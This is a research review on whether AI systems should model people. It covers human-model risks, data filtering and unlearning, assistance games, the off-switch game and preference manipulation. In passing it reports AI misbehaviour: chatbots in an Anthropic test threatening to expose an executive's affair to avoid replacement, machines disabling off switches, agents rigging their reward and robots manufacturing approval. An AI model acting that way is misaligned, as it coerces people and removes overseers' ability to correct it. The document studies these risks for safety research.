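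Their next argument is that a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. With a good psychological model, a system could predict which mistakes its overseers will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react to its behaviour. One reader answered with the counterexample of Taylor, a police data scientist who wants to predict which crimes detectives will never solve, so that they can spend their time on the others. The reader argued that it would be absurd to forbid this just because the program is close to one that plans the perfect crime.

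The counterexample works against the general claim because Taylor's program only outputs a probability. It takes no actions, and nothing rewards it for unsolved crimes. But the argument is stronger when a model of people is available to a system that acts for reward. In the recommender experiment by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a model that only predicted users' choices was enough to train another system to change their tastes. How easily modelling people leads to manipulating them therefore depends on what else the system does and what its designers reward.

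Kumar and Garrabrant's last two arguments apply only if a human model is detailed enough to resemble a person. A detailed simulation of a person might have experiences, and a system could then mistreat huge numbers of simulated people without anyone noticing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Also, people pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well might develop a subsystem with its own goals, which might conflict with what the designers intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people raises this second risk only slightly.

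Neither argument seems urgent for the human models in use now. A model that scores answers for approval is nothing like a simulated person, and even Centaur behaves unlike people when it plays on its own. Leaving out human models might not remove these risks. Minds unlike ours might also be able to suffer, and a system that can't learn from people how to reason has to search for its own way of reasoning. Garrabrant later acknowledged that such a search can also produce subsystems with their own aims.

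### Overseeing a system that thinks about people

In 2021, Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who is more optimistic about them. By then, Garrabrant thought the strongest reason to avoid them was that overseers could not tell honest modelling of people from manipulation, a reason the 2019 post had missed.

He guessed that after twenty years of serious effort, researchers might be able to look inside a very capable system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system that was thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or to serve them in the intended way. If he is right, a ban on thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them, though it would also forbid much harmless thought.

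Monitors that read a model's written reasoning catch some misbehaviour but can't be relied on, and methods for inspecting a model's internal activity are still immature. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, a simple classifier called a probe. Probes had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own models, which had become misleading without anyone intending it, the probe did little better than guessing. This fits Garrabrant's pessimism about detecting manipulation, but it doesn't test his hope that overseers could detect thinking about people more easily.

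Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its work is close to manipulation, but he disputed how much developers could gain by keeping people out of the training process. He thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A system that designs advertising campaigns will model people no matter how its developers train it, while a system that does physics can have a fairly limited model of them even if people provide its feedback.

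Garrabrant replied that careful oversight also puts information about people into a system. Developers can score a physics prediction by comparing it with an experiment. Scoring the reasoning behind the prediction, which is called process feedback, also requires people's views on good reasoning, and the system can learn about people from those views. Shah came to accept this. Using numbers he admitted were invented, he suggested that process feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but increase it by only 1% in a sales system.

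Shah still wanted process feedback, because a system that gets feedback only on its results could reach them by a method that nobody understands or wants. So a developer who removes people from training to prevent manipulation may lose a safeguard against other kinds of failure. Garrabrant thought these risks were too different to rank with any confidence and wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce both.

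Shah's other objection was about systems far beyond human ability. He mostly accepted that an only somewhat superhuman science system would struggle to deceive people it knew nothing about. But he argued that a much more capable system with its own goals would have a reason to acquire resources, and therefore to study the outside world. It could learn about people quickly and then act against them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely forever on a system's ignorance of people.

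### Systems confined to science and engineering

The obvious alternative is AI that works on problems people can state precisely, with solutions they can check without asking anyone's opinion. Narrow examples already exist, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Garrabrant hoped that similar methods could extend to mathematics and physics, perhaps with a simulated environment in which the system tests its ideas. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training in computer-generated virtual worlds, where an AI system would learn much less about people than it would from their writing and videos. They wanted more safety research suited to such systems, including ways to contain them, interrupt them safely and limit their side effects without reference to human preferences.

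The main difficulty with leaving out human models is making good use of the resulting system. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even a system that could prove any theorem, or build things atom by atom, would not by itself produce a future that people want. Someone would still have to turn human problems into exact technical ones, by hand or with the help of a system that doesn't understand people. The technical problems may also reveal something about people, because even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. Some tasks may also need human-like thinking that developers can't separate from human preferences.

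In an example Garrabrant called silly, a science system invents brain scanning and enormously powerful computers, which people could then use to simulate a human who answers hard questions by consulting copies of themselves. The example shows how science alone might lead to something more general, but it brings back the worry about mind crime because it involves simulating people on purpose.

Shah expected systems without human models to be much less useful in many areas. He reasoned that each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things a system might do, so 20 bits leave about one possibility in a million. The most useful systems will have the most bits, and any system with that many bits understands people well. A general rule such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits.

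This creates a competition problem, since other developers could build a more useful system by putting the human model back in. To prevent that, Shah argued, the world would need either very strong international agreement or one developer so far ahead that it could stop the others. That developer's science system would have to help it gain control without considering how society would respond. Shah thought this was possible but unlikely, and that overseeing systems that do model people was a far more promising plan. Garrabrant also gave the science-only plan a small chance of success, but he wanted people to investigate it because he was not satisfied with any of the alternatives.

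### Hiding facts about people

A less drastic idea is to let a system work with people while hiding information about what they are like. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered this as a way to get honest answers. Suppose people train a system by asking questions and rewarding the answers they believe are right. The system could earn the reward by answering honestly or by predicting what its trainers would say. These policies give the same answers until the system knows something its trainers don't, for example that a bridge they consider safe has a hidden crack. If the system knew nothing about people, predicting their answers would be harder, so training might produce honesty instead.

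Christiano decided against the idea. Anything people have made gives some evidence of how they think, so a system would probably learn about them anyway. The training questions and answers could also reveal how its trainers understand the world. He was uneasy about relying on "security through obscurity", which means protecting something by keeping its workings secret. Safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that kept getting better at finding things out. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well, though he might return to this idea if they all failed.

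It would also be difficult to check that the facts had stayed hidden. Garrabrant compared the task to stopping a credit-scoring model from using race. Developers can train a second model to predict each applicant's race from the first model's internal activity, then adjust the first model until the predictions fail. A comment on Christiano's post explains why this is harder for knowledge of people in general. Race varies between applicants, so the second model can't learn the answer in advance. General facts about people don't vary in this way, so the second model could learn them once and then answer correctly, whatever information the first model contained.

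*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, a November 2025 *Noema* article by the law professor Skladany, proposes that legislators hide a narrower set of facts from AI by banning companies from training it on behavioural economics and neuroscience research. The ban would cover work on loss aversion (people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it), anchoring (the first number someone hears affects their later estimates), and how time pressure and reward affect decisions. Skladany calls such bans "datarails" because they would add to the guardrails that limit what a chatbot may say.

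He argues that guardrails always lag behind attempts to get around them. Developers can't anticipate every trick, and some manipulation is hard to spot because it builds up gradually from statements that look harmless. He thinks removing material before training is simpler, and that it should also be cheaper than moderating social media, where companies have to check uploads from hundreds of millions of users as they arrive. Companies would have to document what they removed and show inspectors a random sample of their data, and governments could pay hackers who found banned knowledge in a finished model. He would allow exceptions for medical and public health research and for specialised educational tools.

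Skladany admits that an AI system might work out people's weaknesses from the way they communicate, but says that this is no reason to give up on the ban. His own opening example makes the objection look more serious. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, chatbots with access to an executive's emails found out that he planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. They often threatened to expose the affair. A chatbot doesn't need behavioural economics to think of that threat, since many novels and news stories show that people want to keep affairs secret. The ban would also have a drawback for users, because a chatbot that knew nothing about sales tricks couldn't warn anyone about them.

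### Removing knowledge from systems that learn from human text

Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that researchers could make human models less likely to form by default. The leading systems have developed in the opposite direction, learning first from vast amounts of human text and then from human approval. Anyone who wants to keep knowledge of people out of such a system has to filter the text before training or remove the knowledge afterwards.

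The best evidence for filtering comes from research on dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without documents on topics related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. The resulting models knew much less about the banned topics and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also held up well through 10,000 steps of training on the missing material, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred.

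A filter might work just as well on some of the research that Skladany wants to ban, such as findings about anchoring, which are fairly precise and absent from most documents. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts from a small share of the data and not for general tendencies, such as using toxic language. They point to two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to understand such behaviour to avoid it. A general understanding of what people want and fear isn't quite a tendency, but it is also hard to filter out. A model can pick it up from almost anything people write, so a filter that removed all of it would leave very little to train on.

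Even for precise facts, filtering has practical limits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of AI with broadly human-level abilities, notes that developers have to classify every piece of training data, which is expensive and likely to involve mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when someone supplied it in the prompt. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers could therefore give a filtered model a summary of the research on persuasion and each customer's history. But being able to supply knowledge after training would also make exceptions easier to arrange. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers could connect a filtered model to restricted knowledge only for trusted users, who in Skladany's scheme might be medical researchers.

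Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model after training. Under the DeepMind plan, unlearning is completely successful if restoring the capability would take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Current methods achieve only partial suppression. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most research aims to remove specific pieces of data, and removing abstract ideas is left to future work. Unlearning is also hard to certify because nobody can see clearly how the model absorbed the material.

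More recent work suggests that a broad human model would be especially hard to unlearn. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing antisocial behaviour are different problems, because models represent them differently. It describes earlier research in which training on people's preferences made a model less toxic but left most of the machinery for toxic language in place, so the model was only bypassing it. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) studies the recurring storylines about cause and blame that make a disputed claim seem coherent, which are closer to a human model. It argues that a good test must check whether a storyline returns in new contexts as well as in reworded questions, and that a model which merely refuses to answer has not cleanly unlearned anything. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses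 to discuss loss aversion might still exploit it when selling insurance.

Developers can still choose which tasks to give their most capable systems. Even Shah, who would not put resources into avoiding human models, thinks it is worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. However, a language model doing physics still has the knowledge of people it gained from its training text. Garrabrant's rule would have to prohibit using that knowledge, so overseers would have to monitor the system's reasoning during each task, which is harder than confirming that it had never learned about people.

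## The case for modelling people in order to serve their preferences

Kumar and Garrabrant would keep the most powerful systems ignorant of people, whereas Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would have them study people closely. He thinks the main danger is a machine that treats a fixed objective as certainly correct, because people rarely write down everything they care about. In his book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. By preferences he means everything a person cares about in how the future turns out, which goes far beyond what they click on.

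A machine built to serve people's preferences needs a good model of people, which could also help it manipulate them. Defenders of this design reply that a machine with the right goal would gain nothing by manipulating people.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with someone's behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it. A designer could use this method to work out what a person wants and then give the result to a robot as its objective.

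*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in this plan. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts their reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of its own copy of it. Second, the method assumes people act as if they were alone, making coffee as efficiently as possible. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the steam button does.

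Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the problem as an assistance game between a person and a robot. At each step both act, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ is the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. In this game θ stays fixed, whereas Carroll, Foote and colleagues used the same letter for a cognitive state that a system's actions can change.

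Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without a separate reward for either. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, choosing any combination of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that knew nothing else about the person, and assumed they were acting as if alone, would conclude that they probably liked paperclips much more than staples. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Making one of each would be a mistake if the person were working alone, because it loses 0.04, but here it is the most informative choice. It leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

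### Why an uncertain machine would let people switch it off

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person allow it or press the off switch.

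Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +1 to a person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. The robot therefore does best by deferring, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

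Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a person who decides rationally. If U is the action's value to the person, the gain from deferring, compared with the robot's next best option, is the smaller of two quantities:

- the average benefit from cases where U is positive, counting all other cases as 0
- the average harm from cases where U is negative, counting all other cases as 0

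In the example these are 0.6 and 0.4, so deferring gains 0.4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It falls to zero as the robot becomes certain.

People also make mistakes. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The arithmetic can be extended to include such mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, with p above one half, and let e be the chance that the person decides wrongly. Deferring is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e, and acting at once is worth 2p − 1. So the robot should defer only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. When p is 0.6, the robot should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but when p is 0.95, that threshold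 falls to 5%.

A machine will defer less as it learns more about what someone wants. If its confidence is justified, the person will get what they want more often. But an overconfident machine would overrule people who were right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a machine that ignores an instruction to shut down because a programming error gave its reward function the wrong sign, and argues that many other errors in its model could have the same effect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch.

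Making the machine as uncertain as possible isn't a solution either, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the machine has more actions to choose from. They assume that the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

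### What the design gains over training on approval

In the example so far, the robot takes the person's decision as given. Now suppose it can make sure the person says yes, perhaps by leaving out the drawbacks, for a penalty of 0.1. The person's preference stays the same, so the action is still bad for them with probability 0.4.

| What the robot does | Score by the person's true preference | Score of 1 for each approved action |
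|---|---|---|
| Lets the person decide | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pays 0.1 to secure a yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A guaranteed yes is worth at most 0.2 under the person's true preference, the same as acting at once, and subtracting the 0.1 penalty for securing it leaves 0.1. If the robot is scored on approval instead, the guaranteed yes is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot does better by manipulating the person. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for replacing training on human approval with assistance games. It adds that a chatbot trained to give highly rated single answers has little reason to ask what the user meant, while an assistant that is uncertain about the goal does have a reason to ask.

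Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when rewarded for true correctness, which gives the argument some support. However, the researchers had correct answers to score against. A deployed assistant has no record of what its user truly wants and has to act on an estimate, so the advantage in the table depends on how accurate that estimate is.

The design does less to protect privacy. Anything the assistant learns about θ helps it earn reward, so it benefits from inferring facts the person has not disclosed. A wish to be left alone is also part of θ, and an assistant that knew of this wish would hold back, but it might have to learn a good deal about the person before discovering it.

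### Behaviour doesn't settle what people want

Suppose Alice, whose health problems make fast food a bad idea, orders it most evenings. She might want fast food and be perfectly rational about getting it. She might want to be healthy but give in when she is tired. Or she might hate fast food and always do the opposite of what she wants. The last explanation is absurd, but all three can predict the same orders.

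*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into what they do and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever that observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function fits the behaviour and makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

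Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this measure favours the wrong explanations. A program can describe a person as wanting to do exactly what they do by copying out their behaviour and adding a line or two. A realistic account also has to describe their biases, so it will usually be longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether Alice loves or hates fast food. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since the true explanation could have the shortest code in a contrived one.

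Armstrong and Mindermann leave open that machines can learn preferences, but argue that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. This is a good reply, but it means that someone has to decide which of Alice's choices count as mistakes, and that raises the question of what she would endorse on reflection.

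A designer who adds assumptions may also get them slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that all the usual assumptions, such as that people choose optimally or make random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise, are too simple to be true. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the inferred preferences are highly sensitive to many plausible mistakes in such assumptions.

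A helpful robot can even become impossible to correct if it makes the simple error of assuming that people act as if they were alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. A person wants one of two shapes. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure that they want the second. The person puts a block at the side. The robot reasons that someone building the second shape alone would do this half the time, so its belief in the first shape rises only from 20% to 33%. It then puts a block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If the person had started with the block on top, the robot would have added the one at the side and completed the same wrong shape.

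A robot that expects to be taught does better. It infers that a block at the side means the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have made this clear by putting a block on top. But a person who wasn't trying to teach might put a block at the side while wanting the second shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this robot still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That seems right for the person in the example, who otherwise has no way to get the shape they want, but the robot could still misread someone else.

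### When the learner can rig the lesson

A machine that acts while it is still learning its goal may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success is worth 10 points if the child wants to be a banker but only 1 if the child wants to be a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

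Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the learner can discover but not affect. An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent's colour wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the process isn't riggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

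They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have answered "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the agent treated its goal as half banker and half doctor, so it avoided both parents and went straight for the money. It earned 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. An assistant with the same flaw would avoid asking questions whose answers might make its job harder.

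Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the machine can't affect. If people tell a machine to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward function that someone would have written had they never turned it on, tampering with the envelope is useless. On the grid, an agent with a goal of this kind went for the stethoscope. But designers must settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent. The researchers admit that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

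In theory, an assistance game passes their test because θ is a fixed fact about the person. The robot can choose which evidence to look for, but if it updates its beliefs correctly, it can't expect to shift those beliefs towards an easier goal. The problem returns if engineers replace θ with something they can measure, such as the person's answer when asked, because the robot may be able to change that answer.

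### Preferences that the machine can change

A system that models people's preferences may also be able to change them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, argue that machine learning systems often affect the preferences they learn. They quote Russell, who recognises the problem and describes a recommender that learns to "modify the state of its environment", in this case the user's mind. They explain that when a system learns repeatedly from its own users, it becomes hard to tell learning about them from steering them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems cause such changes.

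This objection weakens the case for assistance games more than the ambiguity of behaviour does. In the worked example, suppose the robot gives up the 0.1 to change the person's mind, and the person now really wants the action. If the designers score the robot by this new preference, it gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the same as it got for manufacturing approval. The design loses its advantage even though the robot is right about what the person wants.

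A defender could score the robot by the person's original preference, which brings the value of manipulation back down to 0.1. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an assistant that always served their old preferences would hinder them. A defender could also let θ vary. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows a new preference in every round, provided that the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. This would cover someone who wants coffee in the morning and tea at night, but not someone whose assistant has talked them into tea. When preferences can depend on earlier rounds, the paper proves "fundamental limitations" on what an assistant can learn. That result covers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the preferences, and real people may be easier to serve.

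An assistant can also influence people's choices even when it shares their goal exactly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a person choosing between ten versions of a software package. The person can see which versions are available, while the assistant knows which are compatible and can hide versions. If it hid the incompatible ones, it would prevent a bad choice by controlling what the person sees.

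### Do assistance games scale?

For years, a more practical objection was that nobody could solve an assistance game of realistic size. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, which makes the problem much easier than it first looks. But planning with hidden information is still very hard, and earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals.

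Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see. A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely. Most guesses about an unknown house are wrong and lose points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

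With a simulated builder, the new assistant cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert saved only about four actions. Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that when they removed a misplaced block or two, the new assistant would remove others like them.

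This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale, but it doesn't test the claim about manipulation, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained on approval. They also had a plan of what each participant was trying to build, so they could study how people act on a known goal instead of inferring the goal from ambiguous behaviour. Nobody can give researchers a similar plan of what someone wants from life. In the study, simulated builders trained only to maximise reward predicted real people badly and finished far too quickly. The best simulation for training assistants combined planning with imitation of five real players.

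A designer could easily lose the benefits of a shared reward. In one failed attempt, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to give the standard method a clearer signal by rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Work published in 2026 has made the theory more precise without removing the difficulty. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the pair's reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. However, the guarantee holds only if the person also follows a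 prescribed algorithm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games that a robot can solve exactly because one well-chosen human action reveals the goal, but they tested their method only on the block puzzle.

Serving many people at once can also give them a reason to misstate their preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards. Someone who knows this may exaggerate their preferences to get more of what they want, and impossibility results from voting theory suggest that no design can fully prevent it. The paper explores a partial remedy in which people show their preferences through choices that affect them, so that to mislead the robot they have to choose options that are worse for themselves.

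Conversation is a harder test than building houses. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people acted as shopping assistants for a customer, played by a language model, who had a particular item in mind. After up to 15 turns of conversation, they ranked 15 items, and their first choice was correct 48% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The questions helped a lot, but people still missed a simple preference in about half the sessions.

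Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how developers could train chatbots in this way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would read the task and judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would get no reward for fooling the user unless it also fooled the judge. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests that the user can't see. This might work well for requests with a definite result, such as a working program. It would be much harder to use for Alice's meals, because someone would first have to write down what she wants. Russell proposed learning from behaviour because people can't reliably do that.

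## The case for aiming at welfare and considered values

If Alice orders fast food most evenings, a delivery app that learns from her orders will keep offering it. Some researchers think an app like this has the wrong goal, even if it predicts her choices well. They argue that what people click on, choose or approve of is poor evidence of what is good for them, so designers should aim at people's good and treat clicks and ratings as clues to it.

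Views differ on what the good is. It could be Alice's welfare (how well her life goes for her), her considered values (what she would endorse after reflection with good information), or the norms that people accept for the job the system does, such as the standards of a good dietitian. These can conflict. Suppose Alice would still choose burgers after learning all about the risks and thinking hard. A system that served her considered values would order them, one that put heavy weight on her health would resist, and one that followed the norms of a good dietitian would explain the risks and leave the decision to her.

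### Welfare

Social media companies that stop maximising engagement need another goal, and Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that avoiding harm is not enough. A news service that never promotes falsehoods still has to decide which true stories to show. The researchers therefore compiled a list of values for recommender systems, drawing on policy documents, research on the BBC's users and existing measures of well-being. They revised it after consulting about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups. For each value, they suggest ways to measure it and product changes that might promote it.

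The list includes well-being, usefulness, privacy, safety and free expression, among other values. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that these values conflict but don't offer a general theory of how to weigh them. Their list is most useful to an engineer who already wants to replace engagement and needs something else to measure.

Philosophers also disagree about what welfare is. Some identify it with pleasure, others with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods, such as health and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they want them. The choice of definition matters when a system can change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagined an assistant that soothes Alice's worries until she eats badly without guilt. She would score well on pleasure and satisfied wants but badly on health, so a designer who measured welfare in either of the first two ways would reward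 the assistant for soothing her.

### Considered values

The most ambitious proposal for serving considered values comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. His 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will choose box A, but in a sense they want box B. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want their volition.

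Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had matured further together. The AI system would act on these wishes where they agree. He meant this as a goal for a machine far more capable than people, acting for everyone, and later described it as an ideal that developers should not attempt with their first such machine.

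The proposal doesn't make today's moral mistakes permanent. If a slave-owning society had built a powerful machine to serve its existing values, the machine would have protected slavery, whereas a machine aimed at what those people would have wanted with more knowledge might not have. The proposal also helps guard against manipulation, because what Alice would want if she were well informed is, in principle, a fact that a system can't change by misleading her now. This resembles the uninfluenceable learning that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues recommend.

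Nobody can observe the well-informed Alice. Her conclusions might depend on which facts she learned first or how long she reflected, and privileging any one version of a person raises formal problems. Predicting her reflections in detail would also take a very detailed model of her, which again raises Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that simulated people might suffer. Designers who want to serve considered values today instead ask people questions that make them stop and think, which is a much cruder method.

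### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should meet the standards appropriate to that role. For a general-purpose chatbot, those are the standards of a good assistant. On this account, raters who compare two answers are judging which one better meets standards such as harmlessness, not revealing what they want from life. The developer uses their judgments to approximate those standards.

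This makes the problem smaller. A good tax adviser can tell that a client's plan is terrible without knowing the client's deepest values, and won't praise it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that nobody can work out what counts as a mistake from behaviour alone. Doing so takes further assumptions, and the role supplies some of them.

However, people have had centuries to decide what they expect of doctors but have hardly begun to decide what they expect of a chatbot that might act as tutor, friend and therapist in a single evening. Their expectations will also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix the standard when developers collect the ratings, with no automatic update after release. Raters can also misapply a good standard. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators were paid to accept only correct answers but still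 accepted many wrong ones from the trained models.

### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

All of these goals are worth the trouble only if people's reactions often diverge from what is good for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting reactions such as replying or lingering, and Twitter had found in its own experiments that it kept people on the site longer. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

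Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary), but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

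So engagement was a passable guide to what people wanted overall, but a bad one for political content. The study observed each user only once, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It also doesn't show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps.

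### Friendly chatbots and well-being

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

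In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But attachment grew over the month, with people feeling sadder when conversations ended. That sadness was about 6 points higher on average with the friendly versions. By the end, people who had used those versions were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

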